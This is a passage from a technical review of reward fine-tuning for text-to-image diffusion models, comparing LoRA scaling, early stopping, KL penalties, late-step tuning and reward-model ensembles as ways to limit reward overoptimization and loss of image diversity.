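The TDPO paper judged variety only by eye, comparing models with aesthetic scores of about 7. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark" and "fish". AlignProp, a backpropagation method similar to DRaFT, produced every image in the same painting style. The images from TDPO and TDPO-R had more varied styles and backgrounds. But all of these images came from the same random seed, so they show how much the images differ between prompts, not whether a model still draws different sharks for different seeds.

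### Scaling a trained LoRA

LoRA scaling multiplies the learned change in the weights by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fully tuned one. Clark and colleagues found that the images change smoothly in between, and suggest that users could adjust $\alpha$ much as they adjust guidance strength. They scaled one of their own large models, tuned on a mixture of three rewards, to $\alpha = 0.75$ to reduce overfitting. (Developers can also add together LoRAs trained on different rewards, which a later section covers.)

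Jena and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the scaled model is the solution to a penalized training problem. Let $f(\theta)$ be the average reward with its sign reversed, so that training minimizes it, and let $\theta^* = \theta_{\text{base}} + \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ be the tuned model. The proof assumes that $\theta^*$ is a minimum and that $f$ is locally convex, or bowl-shaped, around it:

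$$f(\theta) \approx f(\theta^*) + (\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)$$

The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Jena and colleagues then add a penalty for distance from the base model, $\rho\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}})$, where $\rho$ is its weight. At the minimum of the sum, the gradient is zero:

$$H(\theta-\theta^*) + \rho H(\theta-\theta_{\text{base}}) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{1}{1+\rho}\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

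This is the scaled model with $\alpha = 1/(1+\rho)$. Halving the LoRA, for example, corresponds to a penalty weight of 1.

The result is less informative than it sounds because the penalty is a bowl of exactly the same shape as the reward's, centred on the base model. The sum of two such bowls always has a minimum on the line between their centres. Jena and colleagues state the result for an ordinary squared-distance ($L_2$) penalty, but the proof requires the version with $H$. An ordinary penalty would shrink some changes much more than others, as early stopping does.

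The table below shows what share of a weight change each method keeps, assuming simple gradient descent on an idealized quadratic loss. The share is $1-e^{-h\tau}$ for stopping at time $\tau$, $h/(h+\rho)$ for a squared-distance penalty of strength $\rho$, and $\alpha$ for scaling by $\alpha$. Here $h$ is the curvature of the loss along the change, and training makes high-curvature changes quickly.

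| Curvature $h$ | Early stopping, $\tau=1$ | Squared-distance penalty, $\rho=1$ | LoRA scaling, $\alpha=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Early stopping keeps the changes that training makes quickly and mostly prevents the slower ones, while scaling down the LoRA reduces all of them by the same proportion. Which method preserves more variety should therefore depend on when the variety disappears. If slow changes late in training cause the loss, an early checkpoint avoids it. If variety disappears in the first few updates, as it seems to have with the DDPO faces, even an early checkpoint will have lost it, but scaling can undo part of the loss. The difference between the methods is probably smaller in practice, because most of these experiments use a version of the Adam optimizer, which partly evens out how fast the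 changes happen.

Clark and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks the LoRA weights slightly at every training step and so pulls the model towards the base model. It improved their results a little but wasn't essential.

The assumption of local convexity may fail when the base model is far from the tuned one, because the bowl describes the reward only near $\theta^*$ and small values of $\alpha$ move the model far from that point. Developers also often stop training while the reward is still rising, in which case $\theta^*$ isn't a minimum. One can test the assumption by measuring the reward at a few scales. If the bowl extended to the base model, a scaled model would keep $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain in reward, which is 94% at $\alpha=0.75$ and 75% at $\alpha=0.5$. A scaled model that fails this test can still be useful, but the proof no longer explains what it optimizes.

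The same picture suggests why scaling might give a good trade-off between reward and variety. The reward is nearly flat at the bottom of the bowl, so a small step back towards the base model loses very little reward, while variety can change in proportion to the step. If variety recovered linearly, scaling to 0.75 would restore a quarter of what tuning had removed and give up only 6% of the reward gain. In a completely collapsed model, variety is also at its minimum, so it might not recover at first. The argument is only plausible, because the proof covers only the curvature of the reward, not the variety of the images.

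Some evidence that LoRA strength affects diversity comes from outside reward tuning. *FouRA* (2024), which proposes a modified LoRA, tested adapters that teach a model a visual style. At high strengths, ordinary LoRA often produced nearly identical images, as measured by average LPIPS distance.

Jena and colleagues object that LoRA scaling, like KL penalties, acts equally on all denoising steps and weakens the changes the developer wanted.

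### DRaFT's comparison of scaling, stopping and KL

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling, early stopping and a KL penalty, and found that scaling worked best. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps and tested how well the improvement carried over to PickScore. They varied $\alpha$ on a trained model to test scaling, evaluated checkpoints from across the training run to test early stopping, and trained several models with different penalty weights to test the KL penalty.

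This experiment measured transfer between rewards but did not measure diversity, so it supports scaling as a remedy for reward hacking but is not direct evidence that scaling prevents diversity collapse. It is also a fairly lenient test for reward hacking, because HPSv2 and PickScore are similar models and may share some flaws.

The set-up may also have put the other two methods at a disadvantage. Clark and colleagues computed the KL penalty only at the last denoising step, which probably matters least for variety. They also lowered the learning rate during training, from its value at step 1,000 to about a third of that at step 10,000. The early checkpoints therefore came from a noisier phase of training than the final model used for scaling. A short run with its own learning-rate schedule might have made early stopping look better.

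Jena and colleagues measured variety and found that LoRA scaling did better than the KL penalty with one reward model and worse with another (details are in a later section).

Scaling and early stopping have a clearer practical advantage, because they don't need a separate training run for each setting, as a KL penalty does for each weight. After a single run, the developer can try any LoRA scale and, if the program saved checkpoints, several stopping points. The developer can choose a setting after seeing the images, and users can change the LoRA scale for each prompt without extra computation. Finding a good setting still requires generating and evaluating images at each one.

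### LoRA rank

The rank $r$ of a LoRA is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, a rank of 8 means training 20,480 numbers instead of about 1.6 million. Rank limits the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can change, but not the size of the change, so a low rank doesn't guarantee that the model keeps most of its variety. A rank-1 LoRA adds $b\,(a^\top x)$ to the layer's output, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. If $a^\top x$ is about the same for every seed, the LoRA adds about the same vector each time, and a large enough vector could outweigh the differences between seeds.

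Severe collapse does occur at low rank. The DRaFT run on 45 animals and the DRaFT-1 run that collapsed in the ∇-GFlowNet experiments both used rank 8. Jena and colleagues also saw severe collapse with LoRA.

Newer models also lose variety. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, Liu et al. trained LoRAs of rank 32 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, and the images from their baseline method converged on the same faces, poses and even font colours. He et al. also used rank 32, including in the plain GRPO runs that lost variety.

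Each of these experiments used a fixed rank, so they don't show whether a different rank would have preserved more variety. There is very little evidence on that question. The closest experiment is in *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), a paper on learning better starting noise for fast generators. As a comparison, the paper directly tuned SANA-Sprint, a model that can produce an image in one step, on a mixture of four reward models, then measured GenEval accuracy, which was not part of the reward.

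| LoRA rank | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 |
| 128 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.59 |

The lowest rank did the most harm, but the rank comparison didn't include a diversity score. The size of the updates may also have differed between ranks, because LoRA software usually multiplies $BA$ by a constant divided by the rank. At rank 128 the constant was 256, which gives a factor of 2. If it stayed at 256 for rank 8, the factor would have been 32, and the lower-rank model could have changed much faster during training.

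In another experiment in the same paper, which used a simple reward for redness and a LoRA rank of 128, the model collapsed to pure red images after a few training steps unless the learning rate was lowered.

Experiments without a reward model give conflicting results. *Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models* (2025) trained a generator to place a particular desk in new scenes. With LoRA rank 1, the model learned the desk quickly but produced less varied scenes, and eventually it reproduced its training images regardless of the prompt. With rank 64, it learned more slowly and kept more varied scenes and viewpoints. The results were compared by eye, and slower learning alone might explain the difference.

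*Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead favours low ranks. Rank 4 gave the best balance of FID and efficiency, with rank 8 close behind. However, the study used low-resolution images and short training runs, and it reports that the images still looked undertrained. FID also measures both quality and variety, so a better score at low rank doesn't mean the images were more diverse.

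Developers therefore have little basis for choosing a LoRA rank to preserve diversity. A proper test would fine-tune the same model at several ranks, keep the effective size of the updates equal, and compare diversity across seeds at matched rewards.

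## Confining reward tuning to the late denoising steps

LoRA scaling weakens the tuning by the same factor at every denoising step. Another option is to tune only the late steps. Early steps mostly settle an image's layout and subject, and late steps add texture and detail, so this should give images the look that the reward favours while keeping the base model's varied compositions.

### What the early steps decide

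Jena and colleagues illustrate this division with a toy data set that has two narrow clusters of numbers, one around +1 and one around -1. Adding noise moves the centres of the clusters to $+\alpha_t$ and $-\alpha_t$, so they get closer together as the noise grows. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a noisy value $x_t$ came from the upper cluster are roughly

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\alpha_t x_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big) : 1$$

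Early in denoising, when $\alpha_t = 0.1$, a value of 1 has only a 55% chance of ending up in the upper cluster. Late in denoising, when $\alpha_t = 0.9$, a value of 0.9 has a more than 99.9% chance of ending up there. Jena and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran a random sampler from values at several noise levels. The sampler reached both clusters from a very noisy value, but only made small adjustments within a cluster from a nearly clean one.

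Real images have thousands of dimensions. A difference in layout affects many of them, so it probably becomes visible while the image is still very noisy, much earlier than a difference in fur texture.

In *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar tested which denoising steps account for the effect of DDPO tuning. They began each image with the tuned model and switched to the base model after between 2 and 30 of the 40 steps. Most of the tuning's effect on the final image came from the early steps, and switching halfway changed little. The test used only 15 images per reward, but it suggests that DDPO reduces variety mostly in the early steps. Those steps may also produce much of the gain in reward.

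### Training only through late steps

ReFL and DRaFT both restrict the gradient to late steps, though neither team did this to preserve diversity. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) based ReFL on when a reward model can judge an unfinished image. At each of 40 denoising steps, they predicted the finished image and scored the prediction. Every prediction scored badly up to step 15. Good images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and after step 30 the scores generally distinguished good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore stops at a random step among the last ten. Always using the last step made training unstable and gave poor results. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues also gave the reward a small weight and kept training on ordinary captioned images with the diffusion loss.

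*Flash-DMD* (2025) similarly attributes the general preference for late steps to reward models being trained on finished images. Scoring intermediate images also takes extra memory, because each one has to go through the decoder.

DRaFT-K backpropagates the gradient through only the last $K$ denoising steps, which saves computation and avoids the exploding gradients that a long chain of steps can produce. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 with several values of $K$. The base model scored 0.270.

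| Steps in the gradient, $K$ | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

A variant called DRaFT-LV reached 0.354. It adds a little noise to several copies of the finished image, denoises each in one step, and sums the reward gradients, which reduces the variance of the last-step gradient.

### Shared weights spread the change

A diffusion model uses the same network at every step, so truncating the gradient doesn't confine the tuning to late steps. An update that improves the last step changes weights that the first step also uses, and truncation doesn't prevent that change from affecting early steps.

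Clark and colleagues showed that the tuning also affects steps outside the gradient by switching a trained LoRA on partway through generation. They ran the base model for the first steps of a 50-step sampler and the tuned model for the last $M$ steps, with $M$ between 2 and 50. A LoRA trained through only the last step had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially. It would have had its full effect at $M = 2$ if the tuning had affected only the steps in the gradient. In the reverse test, they switched the LoRA on at the start and off partway through, which also improved the images. They judged the results of both tests by eye.

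Models trained this way can still collapse, as DRaFT-1 did in the ∇-GFlowNet experiments. Jena and colleagues tuned SDXL on PickScore through the last step alone, and its images of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn showed almost no variation in pose or background, although early steps are thought to determine both. In the Adjoint Matching comparison, DRaFT with backpropagation through all 40 steps kept more diversity than the one-step version at nearly the same HPSv2 score. Truncating backpropagation is therefore useful mainly for making training faster and more stable, and there is little evidence that it preserves diversity.

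### Starting from a half-finished image

Hierarchical reward fine-tuning (HRF), by Barceló and colleagues, restricts which denoising steps are sampled for training, as well as which receive gradient updates. It adds noise to a finished image up to a chosen step, then generates several new versions from there. These versions share much of their layout but differ in detail. DDPO then updates only the steps after the starting point, so the reward is used to compare different ways of finishing roughly the same picture.

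The starting point moves between windows during training. In the standard setting, these windows are 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32 steps into a 40-step process, so training from the first window still covers all but the noisiest steps. A second version, HRF-D, automatically selects the starting step that adds the most reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original image.

Barceló and colleagues tested both versions on a small model that generates faces without a prompt. The table shows two of their three rewards, the aesthetic score and the size of the compressed image file. The Vendi scores use CLIP features of 2,142 images.

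| Method | Aesthetic score | Vendi score | File size | Vendi score (file size runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.11 | 10.34 | 17.26 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 | 21.59 | 8.63 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 | 23.81 | 9.84 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 | 38.77 | 10.30 |

On the aesthetic score, HRF kept nearly all its variety but made only a sixth of DDPO's gain, so it may have kept its variety by changing little. HRF-D is more impressive because it made about two-thirds of DDPO's gain and kept 93% of the base model's Vendi score. Even so, an earlier DDPO checkpoint with a score of 5.41 would have been a fairer comparison. HRF-D also used a learning rate 30 times DDPO's.

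When the reward favored large files, both versions beat DDPO on reward and variety, so unmatched rewards can't explain their greater variety. But images that compress badly are full of fine detail and noise, which could inflate the Vendi score. On the third reward, which favored small files, HRF-D and DDPO reached similar rewards, and every tuned model had a higher Vendi score than the base model.

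HRF also doesn't solve the problem of shared weights. When the tuned model generates an image from pure noise, it uses its changed weights at the early steps too, even though fine-tuning didn't train it on those steps.

### Handing over from the base model

The reliable way to keep the tuning out of the early steps is not to use the tuned model there. Jena and colleagues' annealed importance guidance (AIG) computes both models' predictions at every step and mixes them:

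$$\epsilon_{\text{AIG}} = \gamma(t)\,\epsilon_{\text{base}} + \big(1-\gamma(t)\big)\,\epsilon_\theta, \qquad \gamma(t) = 1 - \Big(\frac{T-t}{T}\Big)^p$$

The base model's share, $\gamma(t)$, falls from 1 at the start of denoising to 0 at the end. With $p = 2$, the setting Jena and colleagues used for their sample images, the share is 94% a quarter of the way through, 75% halfway and 44% at three-quarters. A larger $p$ keeps the share high for longer.

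AIG needs no retraining, so users can adjust the schedule after seeing the images, but running both models takes roughly twice the computation. The name comes from annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from one distribution to another and corrects the samples with weights. AIG also makes a gradual change but omits the correction, so there is no guarantee about the final distribution. Jena and colleagues still report a better reward-diversity frontier than with KL penalties or LoRA scaling (a later section gives the measurements).

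*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule called combined generation, in which the base model runs alone up to a chosen step and the tuned model runs alone after it. This takes no more denoising computation than ordinary generation. It also guarantees that the half-finished images at the switch have exactly the base model's distribution, however badly the tuned model has collapsed. In effect, the method deliberately introduces the starting-noise bias from optimal control, since the tuned model can't undo what was determined in the earlier steps. The guarantee doesn't cover features set in the late steps, so images with different poses could still converge on the same lighting or fur.

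### Building the handover into training

A model tuned with ordinary ReFL isn't well suited to taking over from the base model late in denoising. Sorokin and colleagues found that, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the tuned model had to run for about 30 of the 40 steps to produce high-quality images, which leaves only 10 for the base model. They attribute this to ReFL generating its training images with the tuned model from start to finish, so the model can make many of its improvements early and has less to change at the end.

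ImageReFL trains the model specifically for the late denoising steps. It adds noise to a real photograph up to an intermediate step, lets the tuned model finish the image from there, and backpropagates the reward through the last step. Training on the reward alone led to severe overfitting, so Sorokin and colleagues added the ordinary diffusion loss and used a standard ReFL update every fourth training step. The resulting model was needed for only the last 10 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last 5 on SDXL.

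The table shows their results for models tuned on HPSv2.1. MPS and ImageReward are preference models that they did not train on. Diversity is the average distance between the DINO features of five images generated for the same prompt.

| Base model | Method | Steps by tuned model | HPSv2.1 | MPS | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | ReFL | 40 | 37.80 | 15.50 | 1.16 | 0.172 |
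| | ReFL with AIG | mixed | 36.07 | 14.94 | 1.02 | 0.231 |
| | ReFL, combined | 30 | 36.83 | 15.45 | 1.07 | 0.220 |
| | ImageReFL | 10 | 37.00 | 15.55 | 1.18 | 0.220 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 40 | 39.31 | 16.36 | 1.48 | 0.153 |
| | ReFL with AIG | mixed | 37.48 | 15.71 | 1.30 | 0.233 |
| | ReFL, combined | 20 | 37.02 | 16.32 | 1.45 | 0.232 |
| | ImageReFL | 5 | 37.00 | 16.32 | 1.52 | 0.212 |

Combined generation made an ordinary ReFL model much more varied, raising diversity by 28% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 51% on SDXL. Part of the training reward was lost, but MPS barely moved. (The table has no row for the untuned models, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety survived.)

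ImageReFL's special training did not add variety, which seems to come from the handover itself. On SDXL, ImageReFL was less diverse than the combined ReFL model at the same HPSv2.1 score, and the results were similar with PickScore as the training reward. The training did improve quality as measured by some rewards it didn't use, such as ImageReward.

Whether ImageReFL or AIG performs better depends on which reward one trusts. On SDXL, AIG scored slightly higher than ImageReFL on diversity and on HPSv2.1, the training reward, but lower on both held-out rewards. Sorokin and colleagues attribute AIG's higher training reward to overfitting, which is plausible, but they tested AIG at only one setting.

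In a study, 20 participants found ImageReFL's images more diverse than ReFL's in 69% to 77% of comparisons. They also found its images more attractive in three of the four settings. The exception was Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on HPSv2.1, where ImageReFL won 46% of the comparisons on attractiveness.

In these experiments, the base model used classifier-free guidance and the tuned models did not, so some of the handover methods' improvement in matching the prompts may come from guidance in the early steps. Sorokin and colleagues tuned the whole denoising network and therefore had to store two sets of weights, which they name as a main limitation. With a LoRA, the program could instead switch on the added matrices at the handover.

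### Late tuning and surface flaws

Tuning only the late denoising steps can concentrate reward hacking there. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore at the noisiest quarter of noise levels, the cleanest quarter or all of them. Their method can train at very noisy levels because it adds known noise to a finished image, uses the model to remove only a small part of it and subtracts the rest exactly. For each of 200 prompts, annotators looked at one image from each model and marked the worst one if any looked oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail. The model tuned only at the cleanest levels had the highest rate of such flaws, probably because PickScore gives smooth images higher scores.

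Shen and colleagues did not measure variety, so this result doesn't contradict the case for protecting the early steps. It does suggest that a developer who tunes only the late steps needs to watch for flaws in texture and colour. Tuning only the early steps might avoid those flaws, but it could make the layouts less varied.

### Rewards that depend on layout

Late tuning works best for a change of style. Jena and colleagues point out that AIG assumes there is a high-reward image close to each kind of image the base model makes. This is usually true for style, since almost any picture of a cat has a more attractive version with the same pose. The assumption is often false for the number of objects or their positions. If the base model has laid out three wolves for the prompt "four wolves in the park", the tuned model can improve their fur but can't easily add a fourth. Accordingly, AIG improved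 image quality a lot in their experiments, but not how well images matched their prompts.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested a reward for mirror symmetry, which depends on the whole layout of an image. Their method, DRTune, trains five evenly spaced steps out of 50. It blocks the gradient through the network's input, so the reward's gradient reaches early steps without exploding. The table compares its asymmetry (lower is better) with that of other methods after two hours of training on four A100 GPUs.

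| Method | Steps in the gradient | PickScore | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL | one of the last 20 | 0.2491 | 0.733 |
| DRaFT-LV | last | 0.2477 | 0.765 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.2456 | 0.725 |
| AlignProp | random, mostly late | 0.2297 | 0.784 |
| DRTune | 5, evenly spaced | 0.2492 | 0.055 |

ReFL did as well as DRTune on PickScore, so training only the late steps was enough for a general preference reward. Only DRTune succeeded on the symmetry reward. AlignProp failed even though it sometimes trains early steps, probably because it trained too slowly in the time allowed, so training early steps isn't sufficient by itself.

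Gradients from the late steps can still change some of an image's content, however. When Wu and colleagues rewarded images for leaving out books that the prompt had asked for, ReFL removed the books almost as completely as DRTune did. The shared weights probably helped by carrying the change to the early steps too. Combined generation leaves the early steps unchanged, so it should be less effective than ReFL on such rewards. A developer can switch to the tuned model earlier to allow larger changes of layout, at the risk of losing variety. *DiverseGRPO*, described later, takes a less strict approach, tuning every step but applying a stronger penalty to the early ones.

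## Combining and correcting reward models

Restricting reward tuning to certain denoising steps leaves a flawed reward unchanged, but developers can also change the reward itself by combining several reward models or correcting a bias in one. Combining them should help because an image that exploits an error in one reward model is less likely to get an inflated score from the others.

Combining reward models helps more when the models make different errors. If three models each overrate 10% of flawed images and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only 0.1% of flawed images. The figure stays at 10% if they all overrate the same images. PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic predictor are all built on CLIP, so their errors are probably far from independent.

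### Ensembles of similar models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all try to measure the same thing, such as which image people prefer. The training program can use the average of their scores, the minimum, or the average less a multiple of their disagreement:

$$\bar r(x) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2$$

The table gives made-up scores for two pictures of a cat. The second is badly oversaturated, and Model 1 overrates it.

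| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum | Average less disagreement ($\lambda=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Oversaturated | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Averaging cuts the oversaturated picture's lead from 0.30 to 0.02 but still ranks it first. Taking the minimum puts it clearly behind. The disagreement penalty also puts it behind, but only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.5.

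Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a paper on language models, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an adversary who chooses how much weight each reward model gets and tries to make the score as low as possible, but pays $c$ times the KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r(x) = -c\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i(x)/c}\Big)$$

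When $c$ is very large, the adversary leaves the weights almost unchanged, and the score is close to the average. As $c$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the model with the lowest score, and the ensemble's score becomes the minimum. In between, the score is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2c$. At $c=0.1$, the oversaturated picture scores 0.62 by the exact formula but 0.52 by the approximation, which is below all three models' scores. A large disagreement penalty can therefore lower the score more than the ensemble justifies. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five models.

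The harsher rules reject good images if even one model underrates them. The models are probably most likely to disagree about unusual images, since these least resemble the training data. Taking the minimum score or penalising disagreement could therefore favour conventional images and reduce variety.

An early test on image generators came from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*. Annotators judged whether 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 matched their prompts, and all four of the reward models that Kim and colleagues tested often disagreed with them. Their method, TextNorm, compares an image's score for its own prompt $c_0$ with its scores for similar but wrong prompts $c_1,\dots,c_m$:

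$$r_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{m} e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how sharply the scores are compared. If the prompt is "two dogs" and the image scores almost as well for "three dogs", the normalized score is low. PickScore alone ranked a matching image above a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. Normalization raised this to 78.0%, and an ensemble of normalized scores from PickScore and ImageReward raised it to 82.2%.

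With supervised tuning, the ensemble won about twice as many human comparisons on prompt alignment as the ordinary reward models did, at similar image quality. With DDPO, it improved alignment even more, but image quality got worse. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because they had adjusted the ensemble to match judgments that were mainly about alignment. They did not measure how varied the images were.

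### Sums of different objectives

Adding up rewards for different objectives has another purpose, which is to stop the generator from improving one quality at the expense of another. An aesthetic predictor and an alignment model should disagree about a beautiful picture of the wrong animal, so their disagreement isn't a sign of error. In one experiment in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 400 steps of tuning on CLIP alone raised the CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered two human-preference scores by 2.8% and 4.4%. Developers of recent models combine objectives. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for example, describes tuning with Flow-GRPO on an aesthetic reward and a text-alignment reward together.

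A sum of rewards needs weights, and there is no obvious way to choose them. Clark and colleagues gave PickScore a weight of 10, HPSv2 a weight of 2 and the aesthetic score a weight of 0.05 in their largest DRaFT run. They tried a few settings and picked one by looking at the images. The weights differ so much mainly because the rewards have gradients of very different sizes. The tuned model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the base model followed it less than half the time. The tuned model also sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt asked for a simple style, so combining three rewards did not prevent that kind of overoptimization.

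*Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined four rewards, for aesthetics, human preference, text alignment and positive emotion, and tried to avoid choosing weights for them. It generates a batch of images and discards any image if another scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. It then applies a policy-gradient update to the remaining images, which form the Pareto set. A marker in the prompt identifies which reward an update is for, and users can later combine the markers to control the balance between rewards. Parrot also tuned a second network that expands short prompts into detailed ones. Lee and colleagues report better results than several baselines on all four qualities.

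The selection weakens as the number of rewards grows. From a batch of eight images with independent scores, the method keeps an average of 2.7 images with two rewards and 5.8 with four, so with four rewards it discards only about a quarter of the batch. Developers still use the idea; *POCA* (2026), for instance, sorts images this way when tuning a generator to render text.

Ba and colleagues use the Pareto set as a target. In one version of their method, the base model generates many images for each prompt in advance, and the program stores the scores of the non-dominated ones. Training then matches each weaker image to one of these stored scores and reduces the squared distance between them. A vision-language model checks for early signs of reward hacking. When it finds them, the program removes the unreliable reward model and returns to an earlier checkpoint. People preferred the resulting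 images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of images improved on all four rewards at once, which average scores would not reveal.

Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to the single global target in earlier methods, which minimize a constant minus the reward for every prompt. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't cause hacking by itself. The stored targets that Ba and colleagues use do change the training, because once an image reaches its target, training stops pushing it to score higher. Many different images could reach the target, which leaves more room for variety than simply maximizing the reward does.

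### A combined reward still has one best image

Ensembles can reduce reward hacking without preventing diversity collapse. An average, a minimum, a weighted sum and a disagreement penalty are all fixed rewards, so the proof that maximizing a reward leads to a single image applies to them too. In the table above, taking the minimum changes which cat is best, but a model that maximized it perfectly would still draw the same natural-looking cat for every seed.

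Parrot's selection depends on the rest of the batch, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. But two identical images never dominate each other, so the selection doesn't discourage copies.

With a KL penalty, averaging reward models can preserve some variety. Suppose two images of cats are equally good, but one reward model happens to score them 0.1 apart. At a KL weight of 0.02, the optimum favors the higher-scoring image by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, relative to the base model. Averaging four models with independent errors typically halves the score difference and reduces this factor to about 12. Adding the four scores instead raises the difference to 0.2 and the factor to about 22,000, because a sum of four rewards is equivalent to an average with a quarter of the KL weight.

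### A weakness that the rewards share

The Janus-Pro experiments by Hong and colleagues show that a flaw no reward model detects can still appear when rewards are combined. They tuned the model on HPS, on the object detector Grounding DINO, on ORM (a vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt), and on HPS and the detector together. Each single reward mainly improved scores of its own kind. The HPS run raised preference and aesthetic scores while object accuracy fell, and the detector and ORM runs did the reverse. The HPS run's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated because HPS dominated the training. Structural errors appeared in all four runs.

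To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 image pairs, each with one clean image and one with visible structural errors, and checked which image each reward model preferred. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.42 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 92 |
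| ImageReward | 0.68 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 2 |

HPS was barely better than guessing, and the detector usually gave both images the same score, so no combination of the two would reliably penalize a bent tennis racket.

Their remedy is ArtifactReward, in the last row. It prompts a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. The model needs no training. Instead, an automatic procedure repeatedly rewrites the prompt so that the answers agree better with about 200 labelled examples.

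Adding ArtifactReward to the combination of HPS and the detector raised the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro's realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.481 to 0.577, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.596 to 0.521. Tuning on HPS alone had also improved this model's realism, but it lowered the 7-billion-parameter version's from 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised the larger model's realism to 0.661.

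These results show that a well-chosen extra reward can fix a specific flaw, but they provide little evidence about variety. Hong and colleagues describe the images from the detector and ORM runs as less diverse, based on visual inspection alone. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diffusion models, where tuning on GenEval alone removes backgrounds and produces repeated structures. It also proposes training on several rewards.

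### Mixing LoRAs trained on separate rewards

Rewards can also be combined after training. Clark and colleagues trained one LoRA on PickScore and another on HPSv2, then added both to the base model:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,\theta_{\text{PickScore}} + b\,\theta_{\text{HPSv2}}$$

The images combined features of both styles and were more saturated and detailed than the base model's. Users can adjust $a$ and $b$ without further training. Combining the two models' predictions at every denoising step would also work, but generation would take twice as long.

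A simple calculation suggests when mixing might reduce reward hacking. Split each LoRA into a part $s$ that both share and a part that is specific to its reward, $d_1$ or $d_2$. Mixing them half and half gives

$$\tfrac12(s+d_1)+\tfrac12(s+d_2) = s + \tfrac12 d_1 + \tfrac12 d_2$$

The shared change keeps its full strength, while each reward-specific change loses half. If PickScore and HPSv2 have different flaws, the mixture should exploit both less. But if both LoRAs have reduced variety in the same way, that loss is part of $s$, and mixing doesn't undo it. Clark and colleagues show only sample images from the mixtures, so we don't know whether the mixtures are more varied than either model. Adding both LoRAs at full strength could easily reduce variety, since it moves the weights further from the base model.

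### D2-Align

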